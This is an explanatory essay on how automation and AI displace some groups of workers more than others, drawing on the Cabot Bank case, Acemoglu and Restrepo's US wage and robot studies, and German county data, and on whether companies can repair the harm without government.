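# How automation harms some groups of workers more than others, and whether companies can repair the harm alone

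## Automation, job loss and the question of who can repair the harm

Automation is the use of machines or software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do tasks that people did before. Examples include power looms, tractors, industrial robots and cheque-reading cameras. Over time automation has made countries richer, because it lets the same number of people produce more. It also takes work away from particular people, who often did the same kind of job, left school at the same stage, or live in the same town. Economists disagree about how large these losses are, how long they last and who should make up for them.

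AI has intensified the dispute. In October 2026 the British bank Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts, about 5 per cent of its workforce, while expanding its use of AI. Sharon Graham, who leads the union Unite, called the technology an "excuse" to discard loyal staff. Barclays responded that it was investing £150 million in employees' skills by 2030. In *AI is coming for bankers*, Cameron (2026) reports that Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, thought it wrong to blame AI for all 5,000 cuts, since the bank was cutting costs and modernising its systems anyway.

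### Tasks, jobs and a bank's back office

A job is made up of tasks, and machines usually take over some of them and leave the rest. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane saw this in the 1990s when they followed two cheque-processing departments at Cabot Bank, one of the twenty biggest banks in the United States. They describe it in *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), an article published by the Boston branch of the US central bank.

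Downstairs, the main job was proof machine operator. She took a packet of several hundred cheques from a customer such as a supermarket, pulled out the staples, turned every cheque the same way, keyed in the amounts, added them up, and looked for the mistake if the total did not match the deposit slip. In 1994 Cabot brought in cameras that photographed the cheques and software that read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read about 57 per cent of them. People still had to remove staples and work out why some deposits did not balance, so managers split the remaining tasks into separate jobs: preparing the paper, keying the amounts the software had missed, and "image balancing", which meant tracing errors on a screen.

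Displacement is the loss of tasks, and sometimes of jobs, when a machine takes over people's work. At Cabot, displacement reduced the number of workers the department needed per million cheques from 67 to 53. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks for people, which offsets displacement. Image balancing is a modest example, because it is partly old work in a new form. Most of the former operators moved into the new arrangement. The image balancers had 36 hours of classroom training and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague, and in 1998 they earned about 10 per cent more than operators had. The people who prepared the paper earned about 5 per cent less.

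A third force is the productivity effect. When automation makes a service cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and both raise demand for workers to do the tasks that machines still cannot do. Workers as a whole gain if this effect and reinstatement together outweigh displacement. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) built a formal model of these forces and applied it to data on US industries. They attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

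A company's growth can be mistaken for a productivity effect. Cabot cut its staffing per cheque without laying anyone off, because the number of cheques it processed each day rose from 1 million in 1988 to 2.8 million a decade later. But most of the growth in its retail business came from buying other banks, whose own staff had presumably processed those cheques before.

Upstairs, where clerks dealt with overdrafts, stopped cheques and suspected fraud, managers used the same technology differently. They merged narrow jobs into broad ones, so that one clerk handled every problem on a given account. Staff numbers fell from 650 to 530 before the cameras were running, and then to 470. Autor, Levy and Murnane credited about two-thirds of the productivity gain to the reorganisation and one-third to the technology. Average pay for the lower-level staff rose from $10.64 an hour in 1988 to $13.50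 in 1998, not adjusted for inflation. The same technology narrowed jobs on one floor of the bank and broadened them on another, so managers had a choice, at least in the short run.

The difference between tasks and jobs matters just as much for AI. Researchers define an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that a technology could do or help with. A highly exposed job may disappear, change, or become better paid, so exposure does not predict job loss. In testimony to the US Senate in 2026, the economist Palagashvili warned against treating the automation of a task as the loss of a job. Palagashvili saw the clearest cause for concern among younger workers entering highly exposed occupations.

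### How a country can gain while some of its workers lose

Suppose a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to watch over them. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) uses this example to show that productivity and employment can move in opposite directions. The remaining worker handles four times the sales, but unless shoppers start buying much more, three people lose their jobs. The shop's owner and perhaps its customers are better off, and the gain might be large enough to compensate the three cashiers in full, but nothing in the market makes anyone pay them. Tawil's historical example is hand-weaving in early nineteenth-century Britain, where wages and employment fell sharply once the mechanised loom spread.

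The job losses at Cabot were less visible because the bank dismissed nobody. About 30 per cent of the upstairs department left every year, and managers hired fewer replacements. High-school graduates had held almost all of the 180 posts that disappeared, and most of the department's staff were women. Managers also began to look for applicants with a record of initiative and problem-solving, which favoured people with some college education. Layoff counts leave out the young women who left school in 1998 and were not hired there, but would have been ten years earlier.

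"Uneven" harm can therefore mean several things, and a group that does badly by one measure may do well by another.

One difference between groups of workers is their chance of losing work. Cabot's high-school graduates faced a higher chance than its managers did. This ranking can change with the technology. Barclays executives, for example, said that 60 per cent of their cuts would fall on support functions, including software developers, who are not usually considered vulnerable.

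The size of the loss also matters. In February 2026, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the US bank JPMorganChase, asked investors to imagine that a button could replace 2 million truck drivers who earn $120,000 a year, and that the next job open to them was stocking shelves for $25,000 (JPMorganChase, *2026 Company Update*, 2026). The figures are Dimon's own, for illustration. A driver might be out of work for only a week, and the unemployment statistics would barely change, but the driver would lose nearly four-fifths of their pay.

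The last factor is the ability to *recover*, which researchers call adaptive capacity. It depends on savings, age, transferable skills and the jobs available nearby. *Tripartite Accountability in AI-Driven Workforce Displacement* (Nwulu and Adepoju, 2026) reviews research finding that drivers tend to be older and less educated than other workers, and that their skills transfer less easily. Americans have moved between states and switched jobs less and less since the 1980s, and when Chinese imports hit particular regions, disability claims and long-term joblessness rose there, according to Truth on the Market (2025). That evidence concerns trade, and automation may distribute job losses differently across regions, but being unable to move makes it harder to recover from either.

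### Four kinds of mitigation

Proposals for softening these losses fall into four groups.

1. *Slowing or steering automation.* An employer or a government can phase a machine in over several years. It can also favour tools that help workers do more over tools that replace them, which is what economists mean by "pro-worker AI". Cabot's vice president upstairs was steering, in this sense, when he set out to create more interesting jobs.
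2. *Moving or retraining staff.* Cabot did this with its image balancers. JPMorganChase says it offers other posts to employees whom AI has displaced.
3. *Replacing lost income.* Unemployment insurance pays people who are out of work. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Dimon's driver would get nothing from unemployment insurance once the shelf-stacking began, but could get something from wage insurance.
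4. *Creating other work.* Governments can hire people directly or subsidise jobs in fields such as education and elderly care. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites a South Korean programme that provided work for about 840,000 people over 60 in 2021.

Different remedies can easily be combined. For the truck drivers, Dimon suggested a five-year phase-in with early retirement, income assistance, relocation and retraining. But the public may not value these remedies equally. Bruenig (2026) reported in *AI could destroy the labor market* that, in a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, 54 per cent of Americans wanted the answer to AI unemployment to be well-paid new jobs and 17 per cent wanted direct income support.

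### What "companies cannot do it alone" means

People who say that private companies cannot repair this harm by themselves may have any of three claims in mind.

They may mean that companies lack the *incentive*. A firm deciding whether to automate compares its own costs with its own savings. Most of the cost of a worker's lean years falls on the worker, the family, the town and the benefits system, and economists call a cost that the firm can ignore like this an externality. Training has a similar problem. Staff who learn generally useful skills may leave for a competitor, so companies as a group train too little, an argument that Nwulu and Adepoju take from the economist Gary Becker. Barclays expects £1.1 billion in gross efficiency savings in 2027 alone, and its £150 million for skills, spread over several years, is less than a seventh of that. The comparison is rough, since the savings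 come from more than job cuts. Firms do have some reason to help. Dimon described the staff his bank had displaced as usually well trained and highly talented, which is a good reason to keep them, but a weaker reason to keep the people who would struggle most elsewhere.

Or they may mean that companies lack the *reach*, because a firm cannot redeploy somebody it never employed. Business Today (2026) reported that JPMorganChase's total headcount stayed at about 318,500 over the year to early 2026, while operations staff fell by 4 per cent, support staff fell by 2 per cent and client-facing roles grew by 4 per cent. Jeremy Barnum, the bank's finance chief, described the same shift to investors, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). These totals are equally consistent with the bank moving its clerks into better jobs and with it letting clerks leave and hiring different people to deal with clients.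 Even if the bank is moving its clerks, the plan does nothing for next year's applicants for clerical work, or for the staff of a rival that shrinks because it automated too slowly.

The remaining possibility is that companies lack the *means or authority*. No haulage firm could support 2 million drivers, and a firm that phased in driverless trucks slowly while its competitors hurried would lose customers to them. Only a government can bind every competitor at once, raise taxes or change the rules on benefits. Governments lack some means of their own, however. US federal agencies have little public data on how quickly firms are adopting AI or how it affects their hiring and firing, and the companies treat what they know as proprietary, according to Brookings' *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development* (2026). (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the Brookings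 Institution's donors.)

These claims call for different evidence and different remedies. If companies lacked only the incentive to repair the harm, their voluntary spending would fall well short of it, and a tax or subsidy might fix that while leaving employers to provide the help. The claim about reach depends on how much of the harm falls on people who never worked for the firm that automated, whom no subsidy for retraining current staff would help. The claim about means gains support whenever a willing, well-funded company tries hard and still fails. "Alone" can mean one company acting by itself or all the employers in an industry acting without the state. A single company is in a much weaker position than employers who share a training fund, which solves some of the poaching problem without state help.

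### The rival positions

Much of the public argument about AI and work is about how many jobs will go and how fast. Tawil sorts that debate into the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, the "patient", who expect slow change over several decades, and the "excited", who expect AI to create more work than it destroys. All three camps still have to decide who should help the people who lose out. There are four main answers to that question.

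One view is that markets will reabsorb displaced workers without special help. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes most of the case for this in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026), arguing that people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work. Farming's share of American workers fell from about a third in the early twentieth century to about 2 per cent by 2017, and workers found other jobs. Spreadsheets eliminated roughly 1 million bookkeeping jobs, but about 1.5 million financial analyst jobs appeared. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, but their average weekly pay rose from 87 to 99 per cent of the private-sector average.

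These are good arguments against permanent mass unemployment, which is George's target, but much weaker ones against lasting harm to a group. The million bookkeepers and the 1.5 million analysts may not be the same people. George infers from the overall employment rate that the former travel agents found work, but that rate would look much the same if many of them had ended up in worse jobs. Higher pay among the remaining agents may partly reflect which agents stayed. George concedes that there will be "painful transitions" and supports retraining, so he is not a pure example of the view. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*, points out that George's firm has invested billions in AI. Lichtenberg's more interesting objection is that if the optimists are wrong, millions of people will depend on a safety net that nobody built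 for them. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, answer that such safety nets have failed before and could themselves leave millions of workers idle.

A second answer is that responsible companies can manage the change. Dimon believes this about his own bank, and told investors "We're going to do it ourselves" about finding work for displaced staff. For the whole economy, he wants business and government to plan together. In the complaint against Barclays, Graham also assumes that employers could keep people employed by upgrading their skills if they chose to.

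Others would rely on the state. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends unemployment insurance, which already exists in all fifty US states and expands automatically when more people lose their jobs, whatever the cause. Bruenig, in the same magazine, also doubts that AI calls for new policy. Both positions leave room for companies to help, but hold that public programmes can provide the support workers need. Unlike an employer's scheme, a state scheme covers people whose old firm has gone bankrupt or will not help. But unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, which the school-leaver whom Cabot never hired would not have.

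Nwulu and Adepoju argue that no single party can handle the displacement of workers by AI, and that employers, workers and governments must act at the same time. They build this argument from two theories and test it against policy and research on institutions in the United States, Germany, Japan and Singapore. Theirs is a narrative review, so it lacks the exhaustive coverage and explicit rules for choosing studies that a systematic review would have. They cite a review of 245 sets of AI ethics guidelines which found that, where the guidelines mentioned disruption to work at all, they set no enforceable standards for who should do what. Because shared responsibility can easily leave no one responsible, Nwulu and Adepoju want each party's obligations spelled out in advance.

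## Which groups lost pay to automation: US wage data since 1980

Between 1980 and 2016 the real hourly pay of American men without a college degree fell by about 6.5 per cent. Over the same years total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, rose by about 30 per cent. Both figures come from *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in its May 2026 issue. It is the later of two studies in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate how much of the divergence in American pay came from automation. *Econometrica* published the earlier one in 2022. The wage data in both end in 2016, so the machines in question are industrial robots, specialised software and other dedicated machinery, and the results say nothing direct about generative AI. (Restrepo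 has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.)

### The task model

In the task model, making anything takes many tasks, and firms give each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo group workers by sex, age band, schooling, race and birthplace, and each group is better at some tasks than at others. A group's pay depends on how many tasks it can still do more cheaply than any other group or machine.

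If a new robot can weld, the men who used to weld have to find work among the tasks their group still does. Firms will hire them all only at lower pay. The size of the pay cut depends on how easily one task can replace another. A car needs both welding and painting, so extra painters add little, and painters' pay drops sharply. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, λ. Acemoglu and Restrepo set it at 0.5, which means that tasks are poor substitutes. At that value, a group that loses 1 per cent of its tasks loses about 2 per cent of its pay.

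The productivity effect works the other way, since growth in output raises demand for every group's remaining tasks. Leaving aside the way groups affect one another, the change in a group's pay is

$$\Delta \ln w_g = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Delta \ln y - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\delta_g$$

where $w_g$ is the pay of group $g$, $y$ is total output and $\delta_g$ is the share of the group's tasks that machines took. Both terms carry the same multiplier, so a group comes out ahead only if output grows by a larger percentage than the share of tasks it lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation raised US output by 14.4 per cent between 1980 and 2016. On this simple version of the formula, any group that lost more than about 14 per cent of its tasks ended up with lower real pay than it would have had without the machines.

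Because the former welders now cost less to employ, firms give them some tasks that other groups used to do, in warehouses for example, and pay falls for the people already there. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a ripple effect. Estimating separately how each of 500 groups affects every other would take 250,000 numbers, so they assume that groups compete more when they held similar jobs in 1980 or have similar age and schooling, and estimate a handful of parameters instead. They find that the displaced group bears about 40 per cent of the loss and that other groups bear the rest. An employer that compensated every welder it replaced would still not compensate the warehouse workers, who may never have worked for it.

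### How to measure a group's lost tasks

Because no statistical agency counts the tasks that machines take over, Acemoglu and Restrepo infer them from each industry's labour share, the part of its income that goes to workers. When a robot replaces welders, money that used to go to wages goes to equipment instead, and the labour share falls. To estimate each group's task losses from that fall, they assume that machines took over only routine tasks, and did so at the same rate for every group within an industry. They classify about a third of all occupations as routine, those with the most routine content in O*NET, a database that describes what each occupation involves.

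To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose an economy has two industries, car parts and hospitals. The labour share falls by 20 per cent in car parts (from 60 to 48 per cent of the industry's income) and by 4 per cent in hospitals. Routine jobs account for 40 per cent of pay in car parts and 20 per cent in hospitals. Machines must therefore have taken half of the routine work in car parts (20 divided by 40) and a fifth in hospitals (4 divided by 20).

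For example, a group of men who left school early might earn 75 per cent of their pay in car parts and 25 per cent in hospitals. In car parts, 60 per cent of their pay comes from routine jobs, and they lose 30 per cent of their tasks. In hospitals, half of their pay comes from routine jobs, and they lose 10 per cent of their tasks. Weighted by pay, they lose 25 per cent of their tasks overall. A group of graduates earns 25 per cent of its pay in car parts, where 20 per cent of that pay comes from routine jobs, and 75 per cent in hospitals, where 10 per cent does. The graduates lose 4 per cent of their tasks. If automation also raises output by 15 per cent, the formula above gives a 20 per cent pay cut for the early leavers and a 22 per cent rise for the graduates, before ripple effects narrow the gap.

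In general terms, a group's task displacement is the sum, over industries $i$, of three things multiplied together:

$$\delta_g = \sum_i \;(\text{share of } g\text{'s pay earned in } i)\times\frac{\text{routine share of } g\text{'s pay in } i}{\text{routine share of all pay in } i}\times(\text{percentage fall in } i\text{'s labour share})$$

The later study adds small corrections to this for cost savings and for lost rents, which make its displacement figures somewhat lower.

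The last term is the weak point, because an industry's labour share can fall for reasons unrelated to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also use a narrower measure, which counts only the part of the fall predicted by three signs of automation: how many robots an industry adopted, and how much its spending on specialised software and on dedicated machinery grew relative to its output. Together, these signs account for a little under half of the differences in how far the labour share fell across 49 US industries from 1987 to 2016.

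### The groups that lost most

Both studies use 500 groups, defined by five levels of schooling, two sexes, five age bands, five racial and ethnic categories, and birth inside or outside the United States. Worse pay growth was strongly associated with greater task loss. In an article on the robotics news site Robohub, Acemoglu summarised the 2022 study as finding that task loss alone explains 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in inequality between groups from 1980 to about 2016.

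The table below divides the workforce into fifths by task displacement, using figures from Acemoglu and Restrepo's (2022) *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”*. Pay is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| Fifth of the workforce | Share of tasks lost | Change in pay, 1980–2016 | Change in employment rate | Men | High school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least displaced | 5% | +27% | none | 80% | 1% |
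| Second | 16% | +6% | −1 point | 62% | 29% |
| Third | 21% | +3% | −4 points | 55% | 87% |
| Fourth | 25% | −5% | −9 points | 66% | 81% |
| Most displaced | 29% | −12% | −16 points | 99% | 99% |

Almost nobody in the most displaced fifth had been to college, while 87 per cent of the least displaced fifth had a degree. Men dominate both of these fifths, because men with little schooling lost the most tasks and men with degrees lost the fewest. Women without degrees mostly fall in between. In 1980 the most displaced men earned slightly more per hour than the fourth fifth, so they had more pay to lose.

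Automation displaced women less than men, which helps explain why the pay gap between the sexes narrowed. In one of the 2022 regressions, which controls for schooling and for changes in the number of workers in each group, women's pay grew by 0.19 log points (about 21 per cent) more than men's. When Acemoglu and Restrepo add task displacement, the difference falls to between 0.09 and 0.13. So part of women's gain relative to men, perhaps a third to a half, came from automation lowering men's pay.

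These wage changes are for groups whose members change over time. Men aged 30 without a high-school diploma in 2016 were not yet born in 1980. They were also a much smaller share of the population than their predecessors, and perhaps a more disadvantaged one, which could lower the group's average pay even without automation. The pattern persists after adjusting for changes in group size, but size is only a rough guide to who remains in a group. Finding out whether a particular welder's pay ever recovered would require data that follow individuals.

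Machines had been displacing workers long before 1980, so the timing of the losses also needs an explanation. Dizikes (2020), in *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, described related work in which Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the jobs lost to automation with the jobs added by new kinds of work. In the industries that automated between 1947 and 1987, machines displaced 17 per cent of jobs and new work added 19 per cent. From 1987 to 2016, machines displaced 16 per cent, but new work added only 10 per cent. Acemoglu added that the new tasks of the 1960s to the 1980s had often gone to low-skill workers, while later ones came more slowly and favoured the highly skilled. By this account, the machines of the 1990s displaced jobs at about the same rate as earlier ones, but displaced factory workers had less new work to move into.

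### What the wage data can show about race

Race affects these estimates through the jobs people held in 1980. Two groups of men with the same age, schooling and birthplace but of different races get different displacement scores only if they earned their pay in different industries or one group did more routine work. If Black men relied more than white men on routine factory jobs in 1980, automation would have widened the racial pay gap among men with identical schooling, and the estimates would reflect this.

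Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure would miss some other ways automation could harm Black workers. It assumes that machines take routine tasks from every group in an industry at the same rate, so it cannot detect a manager who lays off Black machinists first and finds new posts for white ones. One of their measures of well-paid jobs, described below, varies by sex and schooling but not by race. Their main regressions could also overstate the effect of automation, because they control for sex and schooling but not for race. If discrimination held down Black workers' pay for reasons unrelated to machines, and those workers also did more routine work, the regressions would attribute some of the effect of discrimination to automation.

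The 2022 supplement gives separate estimates for men, women and native-born workers, but not for individual racial groups. The two studies are therefore good evidence that routine work hurt the pay of whoever did it, but weak evidence of how much of the pay gap between Black and white Americans came from automation. Measuring that share would require records of who kept their jobs when a particular plant or office automated.

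### Why firms automate the best-paid routine jobs first

A man with a high-school diploma might have earned far more in a unionised car plant than in a shop. The 2022 study left out such differences by assuming that similar workers earn similar pay wherever they work. Economists call the extra pay a worker rent, meaning pay above what a worker could earn in the next best job. It can come from union contracts, bargaining, licensing rules, or an employer's decision to pay extra so that staff work hard and stay. Higher pay that compensates for dangerous or unpleasant work is not a rent.

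Firms have more reason to automate jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the worker could earn elsewhere. In an invented example, two equally capable workers do different jobs, one for $20 an hour and the other for $27, and a machine could do an hour of either job for $22. The firm keeps the $20 worker and replaces the $27 worker, who then takes a $20 job. The firm saves $5 an hour and the worker loses $7. The economy as a whole is $2 an hour worse off, because it spends $22 on a machine to free up a worker whose work elsewhere is worth $20.

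In this example, the firm could not repair the harm alone, because handing over its entire saving would still leave the worker $2 an hour short. The usual argument for compensation assumes that automation creates a surplus large enough for the winners to pay the losers. A more productive machine, costing $12 an hour, would save enough to cover the worker's loss with money left over. Compensation is hardest with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", such as automated telephone menus, which cut costs a little and bring little benefit to anyone else. In *Study*, an MIT News article by Dizikes (2026), Acemoglu says, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

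To find out how often this happened, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for lost rents in two ways.

One test was to compare losses within each group. Workers near the bottom of a group's pay range presumably earn no rents (pay above what they could get elsewhere), so their pay should fall only because demand for the group falls. Workers higher up should lose their rents as well. Pay at the very top should fall less if machines can't do some of the best jobs. The data fit this U-shape. For every 10 percentage points of task displacement, pay fell by about 16 per cent between the 5th and 40th percentiles of an exposed group, by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th, and by about as much at the 99th as at the bottom. The heaviest losses therefore fell on people who were well paid for their group, such as a machinist earning more than most men who had left school at 18.

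After controlling for sex, schooling and how each industry fared, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that pay at the 30th percentile fell by 15.3 per cent for every 10 points of displacement, and they treated this as the general fall in pay. Average pay fell by about 19 per cent, and they attributed the extra 3.7 points, about a fifth of the total, to lost rents. This implies that the automated jobs had paid about 37 per cent more than comparable work, or 28 per cent more after they allowed for differences in working conditions reported in a 1977 survey.

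The other way was to score every type of job by the rent it seems to pay, hold the score fixed, and see whether exposed groups moved from high-scoring jobs to low-scoring ones. They tried four scores:

- The pay premium in each industry and occupation in 1980 implied that automated jobs paid rents of 39 per cent.
- The pay cut that workers suffered after losing a job implied 20 per cent.
- The rate at which workers left for another employer implied 28 per cent, on the reasoning that people rarely walk away from a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere.
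- The rate at which workers quit into unemployment implied 45 per cent.

The four estimates differ by a factor of two depending on the choice of score, but all point the same way. The quit rates are hard to explain if the lost jobs had paid well only because they were unpleasant. Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on 35 per cent. They also find that industries paying higher rents automated more, as the theory predicts.

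### From relative losses to the 52 per cent

Comparing groups can show that one fell behind another, but not whether automation made anybody worse off in absolute terms, because any benefit that reaches all 500 groups drops out of the comparison. To estimate the absolute effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo put their estimates of displacement, ripple effects and rents into the full task model and calculate how automation alone would have changed each group's pay. They then compare the result with what actually happened to pay.

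Automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016. Displacement and its ripple effects supply 42 percentage points, and lost rents supply the other 10. The MIT News article attributes about a fifth of the overall growth in income inequality to lost rents, but that is their share of automation's contribution. Their share of the whole rise is closer to a tenth, and this excludes inequality within groups and income from capital. In the model, automation cut the real pay of men without degrees by 8 per cent and that of women without degrees by 2.2 per cent. Without the lost rents, the men's pay would have fallen by 2.4 per cent and the women's would have risen by the same amount.

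The productivity estimate is the most surprising result and the least certain. Cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity by 3 per cent over the 36 years, but moving workers out of jobs where they produced more value offset 2.7 points, or 90 per cent, of that gain. This assumes that rents in automated jobs were 35 per cent. If they were 20 per cent, the offset would be 60 per cent, which gives the published range of 60 to 90 per cent. If they were 50 per cent, automation would have lowered productivity.

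These estimates assume that a machine saves 30 per cent of the cost of a task in every industry. That figure comes from industrial robots in manufacturing, and Acemoglu and Restrepo say they use it elsewhere for lack of better data. If software in offices and banks saved twice as much, the total gain might be nearly twice as large, and lost rents would offset less than half of it. The assumption matters a lot for the claim that the country gained almost nothing, but not much for the finding that particular groups lost pay.

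### Rival explanations

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that schooling explained 75 per cent of the variation in pay growth between groups, but only 4 to 18 per cent once they added task displacement to the regression. They were testing the most familiar alternative explanation, that technology raised the demand for skill. On that account, computers made graduates more productive and raised their pay, while other workers merely failed to keep up. With schooling alone in the regression, college graduates' pay grew by 0.37 log points (about 45 per cent) more than that of high-school graduates. With displacement included, the difference was close to zero, between −0.03 and 0.04 log points.

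That is a strong result, but schooling and displacement overlap so heavily that it is hard to separate their effects. When Acemoglu and Restrepo also allowed for rising demand for workers who were already well paid in 1980, displacement explained 41 to 48 per cent of the variation, down from 63 to 72. A separate argument does not depend on the regression. As Dizikes reported in 2020, the standard skill-demand model implies that low-skill pay should have grown by about 1 per cent a year since 1963, and productivity by about 2 per cent. Productivity actually grew by about 1.2 per cent a year, and low-skill pay has fallen since the 1970s. That fall is hard to explain if technology helps all workers, only some more than others.

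Trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies could also have lowered the labour share in the industries that bought robots. The 2022 supplement adds imported parts, competition from China, falling union membership, rising mark-ups and the concentration of sales in big firms, one at a time, to the comparison of 49 industries. None has a statistically clear effect, and in each case the three technology measures still explain between 40 and 46 per cent of the differences between industries. With only 49 industries the margins of error are wide, so the results are stronger evidence that automation mattered than that the other factors did not. The industry data also start in 1987, so they miss several earlier years in which American unions were losing members quickly.

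Trade and automation can both have widened the pay gap. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an earlier estimate by Borjas and Ramey that trade raised the pay premium for college graduates by 1.3 to 2.6 log points between 1976 and 1990, and that 15 to 33 per cent of this effect came from lost rents. Imports seem to have destroyed good jobs for people without degrees in much the same way as machines did, but on a smaller scale.

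Minimum wages are a less plausible alternative explanation for these losses, since the largest fell on workers who earned well above the legal minimum. The U-shape remains when Acemoglu and Restrepo control for how many workers in each group the minimum wage affects, and when they drop the groups that averaged less than $10 an hour in 1980. But minimum wages may influence which tasks machines take over, and so which workers are affected. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, model a case in which machines take over moderately complex tasks and leave the simplest ones to people, because low-skill labour is cheap. A minimum wage makes that outcome less likely.

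The decline of unions is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from automation, because a union wage is itself a rent and therefore a reason to automate. If unions had only lost the power to win high pay, wages would have fallen within each job. The job scores would not show this, because Acemoglu and Restrepo hold them fixed and count only movements from one type of job to another. They did find such movements, so weaker bargaining cannot be the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it. A company that moved production from a unionised plant to a non-union one in another industry would also push workers out of high-rent jobs. If those workers were mostly men in routine work, the regressions would count the loss as an effect of automation.

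## Comparing places: robots, jobs, health and votes

Many things besides automation affected American factory workers after 1980, and their effects are hard to separate in national pay statistics. Comparing places helps. Detroit makes cars, which robots weld and paint, while West Palm Beach in Florida has little industry that uses robots. Between 1993 and 2007, Detroit's mix of industries should have brought it about nine more robots per thousand workers than West Palm Beach. If robots destroy jobs, jobs should have become scarcer in places like Detroit.

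In these studies, an industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing, without an operator. Looms, lifts and cranes do not count. The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that surveys robot suppliers, and are broken down by country and industry but not by town.

### Predicting where the robots went

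Because nobody counts robots town by town, researchers predict the number from each area's industries:

$$\text{exposure}_c = \sum_i \;(\text{share of area } c\text{'s jobs in industry } i)\times(\text{new robots per thousand workers in industry } i)$$

Suppose car makers add 50 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A town with 20% of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 10, and a town with 2% has an exposure of 1. Researchers then compare how jobs and pay changed in the two towns.

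The comparison would be misleading if something else caused both the robot purchases and the job losses. American car makers might have bought robots because they were losing customers or fighting their unions, and car towns would then have lost jobs anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, therefore measured the spread of robots in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, partly because their populations were ageing faster. A Swedish car plant's robot purchases depend on what robots can do, and hardly at all on American labour relations. Acemoglu and Restrepo also used each area's mix of industries in 1970, before robots could have changed it.

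This method cannot remove the effect of a shock that hit the same industry in every rich country at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for signs of such a shock. The industries that bought the most robots were not the ones that lost the most to Chinese imports, and their output was growing. The exposed areas had also not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990.

### Six jobs per robot in the United States

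Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. Relative to other zones, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in private-sector jobs by 0.39 percentage points, or about six local jobs per robot. It also lowered hourly pay by 0.77 per cent. In a similar local comparison, the rise in Chinese imports lowered the employed share of the population by about 1 percentage point, two and a half times as much as robots did.

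Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the others were in construction, shops and personal services, because customers had less to spend. A car maker that found new posts for all its welders would have prevented some of these losses, since the welders would have kept buying haircuts. But if it laid them off, retraining its own staff would not have helped hairdressers who lost work as a result. This supports the claim that companies lack the reach to repair the harm.

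The same extra robot lowered men's employment rate by 0.57 percentage points and women's by 0.34. Men's losses were mostly in factories and women's mostly elsewhere. People at every level of schooling below a master's degree lost jobs and pay, and people with a master's or doctorate gained nothing. About three-quarters of those left without jobs stopped looking for work, so they do not appear in the unemployment rate. Claims for retirement and disability benefits rose.

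Wage income fell sharply in exposed zones, but income from other sources, such as profits and dividends, did not change noticeably. Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation is that the owners of the firms that adopt or install robots often live elsewhere. House prices and rents in these zones also fell. A town in this position cannot easily tax the gains from automation to pay for the losses, which is a reason for national governments to be involved.

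The main weakness of this evidence is that it depends heavily on the car industry. The industry's share of local jobs explains 67 per cent of the variation in exposure between zones, so anything else that hurt car towns in those years could distort the result. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated car-industry robots from all others, the two had similar effects on employment, of 0.46 and 0.37 points. This eases the concern, though the estimate for other industries is much less precise. Extending the period to 2014 makes the job loss about 40 per cent smaller and the pay loss about 40 per cent larger. Employment may have partly recovered because workers accepted lower wages.

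### The German exception

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, made the same kind of comparison for 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, yet total employment in the exposed counties did not fall. For each robot, these counties lost about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, while service firms added about 2.

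Under the more cautious of two methods, the effect on total employment in Germany could be anything from a loss of about four jobs per robot to a gain of nearly five. This range excludes the American loss of six, so the two countries do seem to differ, but the German data are too noisy to show that robots had no effect.

German employers mostly kept their existing workers. Manufacturing workers in exposed counties were more likely than others to be at the same plant twenty years later, usually in a different occupation. About half of the fall in manufacturing jobs came from factories hiring fewer young people. Many young people went into services instead, and in exposed counties more of them took degrees and fewer took apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think the young may even have gained in the long run. Like the school-leavers whom Cabot Bank stopped hiring, these young people had not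 been displaced by a firm, so no firm owed them retraining.

Dauth and colleagues offer several possible reasons why Germany did better, none of them proven.

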